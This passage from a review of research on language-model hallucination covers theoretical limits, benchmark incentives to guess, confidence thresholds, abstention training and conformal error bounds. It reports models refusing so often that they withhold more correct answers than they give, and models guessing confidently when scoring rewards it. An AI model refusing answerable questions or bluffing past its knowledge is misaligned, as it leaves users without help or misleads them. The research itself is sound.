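A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee few errors. Books and articles usually appear many times in training text, on their authors' websites, in catalogues and in other works' reference lists. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect invented references, yet they are a well-known kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the models, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

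### How a model can get below the floor

The floor on the error rate disappears if the calibration term, δ, is large enough. Suppose post-training teaches the model in the birthday example to say "I don't know" whenever a birthday was missing from its training text. All of its replies are then above the threshold, but only about 80% of the training distribution is, because the other 20% consists of answers the model has never been given. δ is therefore about 20%, which is enough to remove the floor. OpenAI accordingly describes hallucinations as inevitable "only for base models".

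A model that abstains to avoid errors gives fewer answers and predicts ordinary text less well, but it need not become worse at judging its own chances of being right. For example, it may decline to name a stranger's birthday and still correctly put the chance of each date at 1 in 365. Developers may still choose not to train models to abstain, and OpenAI argues that the usual benchmarks discourage it by rewarding guesses.

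Retrieval offers another way to avoid these errors. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make unsupported statements about a document in its prompt, because software could check each statement against the document and discard those that fail.

### Saying something new

Poor calibration alone doesn't protect a model from errors. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) looked for the weakest property that leads to hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's framework. They call the property they found innovation, which means giving nonzero probability to statements outside the training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because every training statement in that framework is true.

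The converse holds with high probability. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of statements missing from the training data. If all the missing statements are equally likely to be true, each has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. A model that can produce even one of them therefore has at least a 1 − K/|U| chance of being able to produce a falsehood.

Das and Srivastava also bound how often this happens. If there are a million true statements and a billion missing ones, then with 95% probability at least 98% of the model's new statements are false. The model's hallucination rate therefore nearly equals its rate of new statements. They derive another bound by dividing the share of facts missing from the training data by one more than the number of true statements. With a million true statements and 20% of facts missing, this bound implies only that a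 calibrated model's error rate is at least about 0.2 in a million.

These results depend on defining a true statement as one that the source of the training data could have produced. Some correct sums would therefore count as hallucinations, as they do in Banerjee and colleagues' argument from Gödel. The results also depend on the assumption that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true, which rules out inference. A model trained on the statement that Ann is Ben's mother could correctly state that Ben is Ann's child, even if that sentence is new. The theorem is convincing for arbitrary facts, but it doesn't show that a model must be wrong whenever it produces a new statement.

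Das and Srivastava trained small n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews and had people and four language models judge whether the output could be a review. The share of output that failed this test closely tracked the share that was new. This supports the link between new text and hallucination in a simple setting, but judging whether a text could be a review is different from checking its facts. Das and Srivastava add that developers may be able to reduce hallucination without stopping innovation by evaluating a model's output and retraining the model. The framework leaves out such feedback.

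Das and Srivastava describe related work from 2024 by Kleinberg and Mullainathan on what a program can learn from valid examples alone. The program receives strings from an unknown language and must produce new ones. A classic result shows that it may never be able to identify the language, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still reach a point after which all its new strings are valid.

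A program that avoids all errors may have to give up variety. Suppose the language is the multiples of 2, of 4 or of 8, and the examples so far are 8, 16 and 40. A program that continues with other multiples of 8 cannot be wrong, but if the language is the multiples of 2, it leaves out most of the valid numbers. If it tries 6, it may be wrong. Another example could be enough to identify the language here, but with infinitely many candidates, the examples may never do so. According to OpenAI's summary of this work and of a 2025 paper by Kalavasis and colleagues, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

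This trade-off matters less for a tool that answers questions about one company's products than for a general assistant, because only the tool can do its job without most of the true statements a model could produce. The result also doesn't establish how often a model that keeps its variety will be wrong.

### Models with limited memory

A model may lack the memory to distinguish facts from other claims, even if it has been trained on every relevant fact and is free to reject everything else. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) analyses this problem by treating a model as a generalised Bloom filter.

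A Bloom filter is a compact way to record which items belong to a set. It starts as a row of zeros, and several fixed formulas turn each item into positions in that row. Storing an item changes the digits at its positions to 1. When the program later checks an item, it accepts the item if all its positions contain a 1. Suppose one fact uses positions 2 and 5 and another uses positions 3 and 7. The program will then accept a false statement that uses positions 2 and 7. The filter accepts every stored fact, but it also accepts some statements that were never stored.

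When facts are a tiny fraction of all plausible statements, any filter that accepts every fact needs at least log2(1/q) bits of memory per fact, where q is the share of non-facts it also accepts. With ten bits per fact, q can be no lower than 1 in 1,024, and each further bit halves that minimum.

Guo and Li extended this to models that give each statement a confidence score between 0 and 1. They measured errors by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. They proved that the best use of a small memory is to give every fact the same high score, most non-facts a score of zero, and a fraction q of non-facts the same high score as the facts. Forgetting some facts or giving doubtful statements a middling score would be a worse use of the memory. No confidence threshold can then remove the high-scoring non-facts without removing all the facts too.

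The reason is that certainty about a single fact takes a lot of memory. In one experiment, the facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. An exact list of them would take about 58 bits per string, because it has to rule out every other possible string. With only ten bits per string, an exact list could hold about a sixth of them and would never accept a wrong one. A filter with the same memory could recognise all of them but would wrongly accept about one in 1,024 other strings. Guo and Li conclude that eliminating false acceptances takes unlimited memory unless the model rejects everything. That is true in the limit, as the number of plausible statements grows without end. For a finite number, an exact list is possible but takes a lot of memory.

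A small q can still cause many wrong answers. If the model was never given a person's birthday, and it has an independent 1 in 1,024 chance of accepting each of the 365 possible dates, there is a 30% chance that it will accept at least one. With 20 bits per fact instead of ten, that chance falls to about 0.03%. The memory limit therefore doesn't imply a high error rate if the model devotes enough memory to each fact. Guo and Li argue that models often don't, because language and reasoning skills compete for the same memory and do more to reduce the training loss.

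Their experiments fit the theory fairly well. They trained small networks of 8,767 to 33,085 parameters on the random strings. The networks gave some non-facts the same high scores as facts, and the scores implied about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for the errors the networks made. Placing more weight on recognising facts sharply increased false acceptances. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, on 10,000 made-up ID numbers and on 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The fine-tuned models came within 14% to 22% of the minimum. Pretraining made them learn faster but didn't noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and errors.

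A model can't avoid this limit by abstaining as easily as it can avoid the floor for base models. If it has a fixed amount of memory and already uses it as well as possible, making it more cautious also makes it reject more of the facts it was trained on. More memory helps, and so does training that gives facts a larger share of it. Guo and Li note that retrieval also helps, because the model no longer has to store facts that the documents contain.

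### Karpowicz's impossibility theorem

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, argues that the problem can also arise when a model combines the information in its different parts. The paper describes a model's internal components as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge and competing to influence the answer. An ideal answer would have four properties:

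- The components report their knowledge truthfully.
- The answer shows no more confidence than their knowledge supports.
- Every component with relevant knowledge contributes.
- The answer is the best one that the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz proves that when the components compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can guarantee all four. The proof uses the Green–Laffont theorem from economics, which shows that a system that rewards people for reporting their preferences honestly can't always choose the best outcome and also balance its payments. In Karpowicz's model, the imbalance in payments corresponds to excess confidence.

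Two further theorems replace the auction with probabilities. In one, when components give different probabilities to the word the model produces, the loss of their combined forecast differs from the average of their individual losses. Suppose two components give that word probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the model averages them to 50%. The log loss of the combined forecast is 1 bit, while the average of the two individual losses is 1.32 bits. The difference of 0.32 bits would be zero if the components agreed, but it doesn't depend on whether the word makes the sentence true or false.

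Under the other theorem, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have a gap whether or not their components disagree. Karpowicz acknowledges that an analyst can change the gap's size by dividing the network into components differently, without changing the model's output, and that the gap alone cannot show whether an answer is unsupported.

Karpowicz defines hallucination as excess confidence and says that an overconfident answer may be correct, so the theorems don't show that language models must make false statements. The paper reports no experiments to show how often the components of a real model compete in the way the theorems require.

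Karpowicz's own example suggests that a truthful answer is often available. A user asks how talks between two countries ended, and the model has information that they discussed a trade agreement but not about the outcome. It could reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz counts this as a compromise because the user may find it unsatisfying. But the reply is true and uses all the relevant information the model has, so it is not a hallucination in the ordinary sense.

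## The argument that a model can avoid error by declining to answer

A program that may decline questions can avoid false answers altogether. OpenAI describes one that consists of a calculator and a database of questions with their answers. If someone asks for the chemical symbol for gold, the program looks it up, and if someone types "3 + 8", it does the sum. It replies "I don't know" to everything else.

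This example refutes the claim that every question-answering program must hallucinate, as long as abstaining doesn't count as an error. It is also compatible with Imamura's theorem that a program which is never wrong must leave some answerable statements unanswered, since this one leaves almost everything unanswered. But the program needs a correct database and clear questions. An entry naming a country's prime minister can become false after an election, and OpenAI notes that a person who asks about phones may mean landlines and get an answer about mobiles.

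The idea is harder to apply to a language model. A database search either finds the question or doesn't, but a language model has no list of what it has learned, so it has to estimate its chance of being right. OpenAI argues that estimating this chance can be easier than knowing the answer. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to work out how confident to be. Most models have learned something about most subjects, so they usually have to work this out too. Guo and Li's analysis of limited memory suggests that some falsehoods may also pass any useful confidence threshold.

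### Why models guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, so it scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. A model that guessed the birthdays of 3,650 strangers would earn about 10 points more than a model that declined to answer, but it would also make about 3,640 false statements.

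Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from leaderboards that were popular in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including the software test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest refusal can score lower than a reply with hallucinations. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing conclusive.

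Kalai and colleagues also compared GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions. With no instructions about scoring, o4-mini was more accurate, as in OpenAI's earlier figures, by 20.6% to 16.0%. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% correct, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, but its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, or about ten more wrong answers for each additional correct one. Evidently, GPT-5-mini would have got most of the questions it had declined wrong, and its accuracy had been lower because it abstained more often, not because it had less factual knowledge.

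An experiment by Terven and colleagues supports the argument about incentives more directly. They trained three small models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring replies more likely. One version of each model earned a point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, while another also lost points for errors. On a test that penalised errors, the second version of each model scored higher on both sets of questions. Qwen3-14B, the largest model, averaged 0.03 on trivia questions when trained with the penalty and −0.13 when trained without it. Declining every question would have scored zero. The second version was likely to have some advantage, because it had trained on the kind of score that the test used.

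Commercial developers don't necessarily train on benchmark scores in this way, and OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations still matter because developers consult the scores when they choose data and training methods and decide which model to release. Kalai and colleagues do not estimate how much of the hallucination in released models comes from this influence.

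### Confidence thresholds

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. The average score from answering is

p − L(1 − p).

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If t stands for that threshold, then L = t/(1 − t). A tester who wants models to answer only when they are more than 75% likely to be right should therefore set a penalty of 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (OpenAI's 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would give a threshold of two-thirds.)

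| Confidence threshold | Penalty for an error | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A tester can get the same effect by rewarding abstention. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention t points and a wrong answer 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p is above t. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their prompts because it is easier to explain.

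Some Indian entrance exams penalise wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompts of benchmarks that developers already compete on, an approach they call an open rubric. They argue for stating it because the right amount of caution depends on the use. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, but an invented weight limit for a lift could do a great deal. If the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a model that answers more often or one that abstains more often scores better. If it is stated, one model can do well at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains.

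### The experiment in *Nature*

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each model with and without a consistency check, in which the model answered the question twice, independently, and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the software returned the first answer. Otherwise, it returned "I don't know".

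Kalai and colleagues report the average scores below. Each pair lists the score without the check, then the score with it.

| | No rule in prompt, penalty 0 | No rule in prompt, penalty 1 | Rule in prompt, penalty 0 | Rule in prompt, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
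| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A score with no penalty is accuracy. When the prompt contained no rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. Every score rose in the other three columns, but the gains in the third column came from a different method. The prompt for that column didn't allow abstaining, so the researchers replaced the consistency check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers.

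The score with a penalty of 1 is accuracy minus the error rate, so readers can also calculate the error rate and coverage from the first two columns, to within a percentage point or two.

| No rule in prompt | Error rate | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 99% → 70% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 93% → 56% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 96% → 51% | 49% → 29% |
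| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 67% → 54% | 45% → 37% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It can't catch a mistake that a model makes twice, and a quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave were wrong.

The researchers also stated penalties of 3 and 9 in the prompt. Without the check, all four models then scored below zero, while a model that always abstains would score exactly zero. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. In all cases but one, the models responded to the rule by abstaining more as the threshold rose, but they were too confident to abstain often enough.

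### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A model that reads a scoring rule may abstain more often without applying the rule's threshold. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from successive stages of their post-training. Moon used the wording of Kalai and colleagues' rule with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to half of the prompts. The table gives the average share of 500 questions that the models declined to answer.

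| | No rule | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Models already declining 93% of questions had little room to abstain more, but Moon also tested some larger models that declined between 38% and 66%, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

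Some individual decisions were also inconsistent. If a model's confidence in an answer doesn't depend on the threshold, it should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the added line, the 12 versions did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did it on 40%. Other wording changes also had large effects. Stating the 75% threshold as a penalty in points led to 24% abstention, while permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, led to 55%.

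At the 75% threshold, all 12 versions scored below a model that always abstains, as Kalai and colleagues' four models had. Moon's results do not show that the largest commercial models ignore thresholds, since those four mostly abstained more as the threshold rose. One of the larger open models, OLMo 2 32B, scored well above zero at 75%. But a high abstention rate is not enough to show that a model abstains according to its chance of being right.

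### What happens inside the model

To follow a threshold, a model must estimate its chance of being right and compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon tested the comparison by supplying the estimate. The prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", and the scoring rule. The model then had to give the answer or abstain. At 70%, it should answer under a 50% threshold and abstain under a 90% one.

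On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers. Some models can therefore partly make the comparison, but they do it much less when their own answer is present. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46 on this test with its answer present, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention on ordinary questions by only 3.4 points.

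The models have some information about when they are right. Moon showed each model its answer in a new chat, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability the model gave to "true". Given one correct and one incorrect answer, this measure ranked the correct one higher 66% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. It is less clear how far the models' own decisions used this information, because the result changed with the grading method.

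Moon also describes a 2026 study in which Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's confidence predicts whether it abstains and, in one model, helps to cause the decision. The large models in that study abstained more as the confidence threshold in the prompt rose, but they did not follow it closely. GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was 10%. The threshold thus seems to influence abstention less than the model's confidence does.

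Software can make the comparison instead. Moon used questions with known answers to convert the "true" measure into a probability of being correct, then released an answer only if that probability was above the threshold. This method answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. It scored clearly higher than the prompt with the "I abstain" line at the 50% threshold, but there was no clear difference at 75%.

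Those results depended on setting the cut-off with questions similar to the ones it was tested on. When Moon set it on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, it let through too many wrong answers. At the 75% threshold, it answered 29% of the questions and scored below both the prompt and a model that always abstains. A cut-off set on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was cautious and beat the prompt at the 50% threshold. Terven and colleagues' answer filter also did worse when moved from trivia to a second set of questions. A company that sets a cut-off on easy questions could therefore get many more errors than it expects on hard ones.

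### Training a model to abstain

Terven and colleagues also tried to teach Qwen3-14B to abstain through reinforcement learning. A correct answer scored 1 − t points, a wrong answer lost t points and an abstention scored zero, so answering raised the expected score when the chance of being right was above t. They trained four variants of the method, each three times, on 504 trivia questions.

Before this training, the model answered 79% of the trivia test questions, and 43% of its answers were wrong. Afterwards, the four variants answered between 28% and 46% of the questions, and 22% to 31% of their answers were wrong. Their average scores were between −0.03 and 0.01, about the same as a model would get by declining every question. The differences between variants were inconclusive. All four scored below zero on NQ-Open, the second set of questions.

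One difficulty is that the threshold t affects training only if the eight replies the model produces for each question include both answers and abstentions, and an overconfident model rarely abstains. The training favours replies that score better than the others. Suppose all eight replies are answers, and four are correct. With t at 65%, a correct answer earns 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65. With t at 85%, they earn 0.15 and −0.85. The gap is 1 point in both cases, so the training has the same effect.

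Moon trained the OLMo 3 7B model directly on examples of when to answer and when to decline at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a 30% threshold, where it should have answered more. After training at four thresholds, the share of questions it answered fell as the threshold rose, from 64% at 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. Both versions stopped abstaining almost entirely when Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words," and coverage at the 75% threshold rose to about 93%.

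Training worked better on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. At the 75% threshold, which the training examples had not included, its score rose from −0.05 to 0.09. This result comes from a single training run tested on 500 questions, but it suggests that the failure on OLMo 3 isn't general. Moon also cites Mohamadi and colleagues, who trained a separate model for each penalty. At high penalties, those models did better than a cut-off applied by software. Che and colleagues, whom Moon also cites, found that reinforcement learning can make a model decline everything.

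### The cost of declining too often

An assistant that declines every question is useless, and one that declines most of them may not be much better. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked the model for its best guess after each refusal, so that they could count how many correct answers it had withheld.

Telling GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain reduced the share of PopQA questions it answered from 97% to 29%, and its error rate among those answers from 53% to 22%. Per 1,000 questions, it gave about 226 correct answers and 64 wrong ones, and refused 710 times. Its best guess would have been right in about 257 of the refusals, so it withheld more correct answers than it gave. The same instruction reduced the share of questions answered by Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to 0.2%.

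Zong and colleagues got a better balance with a prompt that included a request for a confidence score, principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence", and a reward of 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for an abstention. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions and kept 81% of its correct answers, but 36% of the answers it gave were wrong. With those rewards, a model should answer only when it is more than 70% likely to be right. GPT-5 mini was right on about 64% of its answers, so it was still overconfident and would have earned more by declining every question.

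These results support Yona and colleagues' doubt that models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to abstain without withholding many correct answers. If models got better at telling them apart, they would make fewer errors and also refuse fewer questions unnecessarily. Otherwise, a developer can reduce one problem only by making the other worse.

Whether avoiding errors is worth losing some correct answers depends on how much harm an error does. In the *Nature* experiment, with no rule in the prompt, the consistency check removed about 30 wrong answers and about 7 correct ones per 100 questions for GPT-5. If a refusal does no harm, this is worthwhile when a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed 19 wrong answers and 10 correct ones, so the threshold is about half.

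A refusal usually inconveniences the user, who has to look elsewhere. If a refusal loses a points and a wrong answer loses L, answering is the better choice when p is above (L − a)/(1 + L). With L set to 3, the threshold is 75% if refusals carry no penalty and 50% if they lose 1 point. The experiments described here all used benchmark questions, so they can't show how many refusals users would accept. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so the developer has to choose one for them.

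Developers have accepted that some models will answer fewer questions. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it declines to answer about half of the questions in SimpleQA, and Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of them in the *Nature* experiment. Declining still lowers a model's score on leaderboards that rank by accuracy. When the prompt told Claude Opus 4.5 never to abstain, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example of a developer using accuracy as its main SimpleQA figure.

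A model can also give a less specific answer instead of refusing. OpenAI suggests that a model unsure of a date could say "Sometime in autumn" rather than "September 30". It calls a model behaviourally calibrated if the model gives the most useful answer for which its confidence reaches the threshold. A less specific answer would keep some of the information that a refusal loses, but a benchmark that accepts only the exact date would give it no credit.

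## The argument that errors can be kept below a stated rate

A model that answers only when its confidence passes a threshold relies on its own estimate of its chance of being right, and that estimate is often too high. A developer can instead test the model on questions with known answers and use the results to decide which replies to release. This can support a bound on the error rate, but it can't guarantee that there will be no errors.

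*Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) uses learning theory to derive limits on the probability that a model hallucinates on a particular kind of input. Each limit adds a penalty for the model's complexity to the error rate seen in training. Gumaan says these limits are mostly conceptual because the penalty is hard to calculate for a large neural network. Testing a finished model on fresh questions removes the need for this penalty.

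### What an error-free test shows

Suppose a tool answers n independent questions without a mistake. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model answers n test questions without a mistake, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 correct answers the limit is 0.99%, which supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%. A single mistake in 300 answers raises the limit to about 1.6%. Supporting "below 0.1%" takes about 3,000 correct answers with no mistakes. The limit shrinks as the test grows, but no finite test brings it to zero.

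The rule applies to a single test planned in advance. A tool with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing any given 300-question test, but about a 63% chance of passing at least one of 20 such tests. Running 20 tests and reporting only one that the tool passed would be misleading.

### Choosing a cut-off from labelled questions

Few models answer 300 hard questions without a mistake, so a developer who wants a low error rate usually has to withhold some answers. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods for deciding how many. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, used it as follows:

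1. Collect calibration questions, which have known answers and resemble the questions users will ask.
2. Generate an answer to each one and score the model's confidence in it. In their main experiments, Gemini Pro gave one main answer and ten others, and the score was the number of the ten that matched the main one.
3. For each possible cut-off, count the questions that the model would have answered wrongly. Call this number W.
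4. Choose the lowest cut-off at which (W + 1)/(n + 1) is no higher than the target error rate, where n is the number of calibration questions.
5. Answer a new question if its score reaches the cut-off, and abstain otherwise.

With 999 calibration questions and a 5% target, W + 1 can be at most 50, so the rule allows up to 49 wrong answers. The figures below are invented to show how the choice works.

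| Matches required | Questions answered | Answered wrongly | Error rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 700 | 71 | 7.1% | 10.1% |
| 7 | 650 | 58 | 5.8% | 8.9% |
| 8 | 600 | 49 | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| 9 | 480 | 31 | 3.1% | 6.5% |

The developer would require eight matches. The chance that the tool answers a new question wrongly is then at most 5%.

If the developer knew the right answer to the new question, they could choose the lowest cut-off that leaves at most 50 wrong answers among all 1,000 questions. The new question is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that its answer is one of the wrong ones would be at most 5%. Because the developer doesn't know the right answer, they allow only 49 wrong answers among the other 999. Even if the new answer is also wrong, the total is at most 50, so this cut-off is at least as strict as the first. A stricter cut-off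 can turn wrong answers into abstentions but can't create new wrong answers, so the 5% limit still holds.

The limit applies to the error rate over all questions, including those the model declines to answer. If the limit is 5% and the model answers 60% of questions, the error rate among its answers could be as high as 5/60, or about 8%.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and an unlucky set can produce a cut-off that is too loose. To have 95% confidence in the cut-off from one particular set, the developer has to allow at most 38 wrong answers instead of 49, because a tool with a true error rate of 5% has less than a 5% chance of making so few. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested several methods with this stronger guarantee, and the best performed about as well as the simpler rule when there were enough calibration questions.

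The guarantee holds even with a poor confidence score, but the system then declines more questions. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compared scores on several datasets, including Temporal Sequences, which asks questions such as when Jennifer could have gone to the library, given where other people saw her that day. They used 3,200 calibration questions and a target error rate of 10%. With a score based on the model's one-step estimate of the number of matches, the error rate was 8.2% and the system declined 11.7% of questions. When they instead used the probability the model gave to the text of its answer, the error rate was 8.4%, but the system declined 21.9% of questions.

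These error rates may be underestimates, because Gemini Pro also judged whether each answer matched the correct one. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand and set the grading so that four were mistaken. They calculated that the true error rate could be, on average, up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one. The true rate could therefore be about 13%, above the 10% target. A developer could allow for this by calibrating to 5% instead, but the model would then refuse more often.

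### Bounding the error rate among answers

The error rate among answers is harder to bound because a stricter cut-off can increase it. The counting argument works because a stricter cut-off never increases the number of wrong answers. If a stricter cut-off in the example withheld 20 more answers, all of them correct, 49 of the remaining 580 would be wrong, or 8.4% instead of 8.2%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), the paper that introduced the rule in step 4, shows that the rule can miss its target by any amount when a stricter cut-off can increase the quantity being controlled.

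One solution is to calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate among the answers that pass each cut-off. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses the Clopper–Pearson limit, which extends the calculation for an error-free test to tests with some errors. For 49 wrong answers out of 600, the 95% upper limit is just over 10%. COIN picks the loosest cut-off whose limit is below the target error rate. With a target of 15%, it kept 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

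When many cut-offs are tried, one may pass by luck, as with running many tests. *COIN* does not correct for this, on the grounds that the error rate among answers typically rises as the cut-off is loosened. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) more safely divides the permitted 5% chance of failure among all the cut-offs. With 20 cut-offs, each gets 0.25%, and the upper limit on the error rate for 49 wrong answers out of 600 rises to about 12%.

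Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead measures how far the cut-off moves when one calibration question is removed. If it hardly moves, a single new question is unlikely to upset the result. The guarantee is then the target plus an allowance for the movement. For example, with 999 calibration questions, a 5% target and a cut-off that moves past at most five questions on average, the allowance is 0.95 percentage points. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, point out that the argument supports this allowance only if it is divided by the coverage. The allowance would then be about 1.6 points at 60% coverage, and could exceed the target at low coverage.

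Wang and colleagues also constructed a case in which LEC, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, misses its target. With 25 calibration questions and a target of 20%, its error rate among answers is 20.8%, which disproves the guarantee. Their new method starts from a strict cut-off that has passed a test on separate questions, then uses the calibration questions to loosen it by a limited number of steps. The table shows results for the less cautious of the new method's two versions on four Qwen models, with a 20% target.

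| | Coverage, new method | Error rate among answers, new method | Coverage, LEC | Error rate among answers, LEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 61–78% | 7.8–8.8% | 95–100% | 16.0–20.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 93–100% | 4.7–8.3% | 100% | 4.7–10.4% |
| TriviaQA | 0.4–39% | 9.1–12.2% | 35–64% | 19.9–20.2% |

The new method stayed far below the target error rate, so it withheld many answers unnecessarily. On TriviaQA, it declined 99.6% of the questions with one model to guarantee that fewer than 20% of its answers would be wrong. With the same model, LEC answered 35% of the questions and 19.9% of its answers were wrong, so most of the lost coverage resulted from what the proof required. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) offers a weaker guarantee, which holds only as the number of calibration questions becomes very large.

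### Removing doubtful claims from long answers

A long answer can contain both true and false claims, so withholding all of it may discard a lot of correct information. The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of withholding an unsupported date while keeping a supported location.

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduces conformal factuality, a way to keep errors below a stated rate with a guarantee. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims. It then writes five more answers, and each claim's score is the number of those answers that contain it. For each calibration question, the researchers find the lowest cut-off score that leaves only correct claims.

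The tests used 25 calibration questions at a time. For an 80% target, the chosen cut-off was the 21st lowest of the 25 safe cut-offs. A new question's safe cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 26 positions relative to those 25, so the chosen cut-off is strict enough with probability at least 21/26, or about 81%. The software removes every claim that scores below the chosen cut-off, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a paragraph. The guarantee covers the whole answer, so one false claim among ten true ones counts as a failure.

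On short biographies, the method raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%, but removed around half of the claims. On questions typed into Google, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims. On maths problems, it achieved a similar gain and removed about a tenth. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, it removed his date and place of birth and three award nominations, but kept his work for *The Globe and Mail*.

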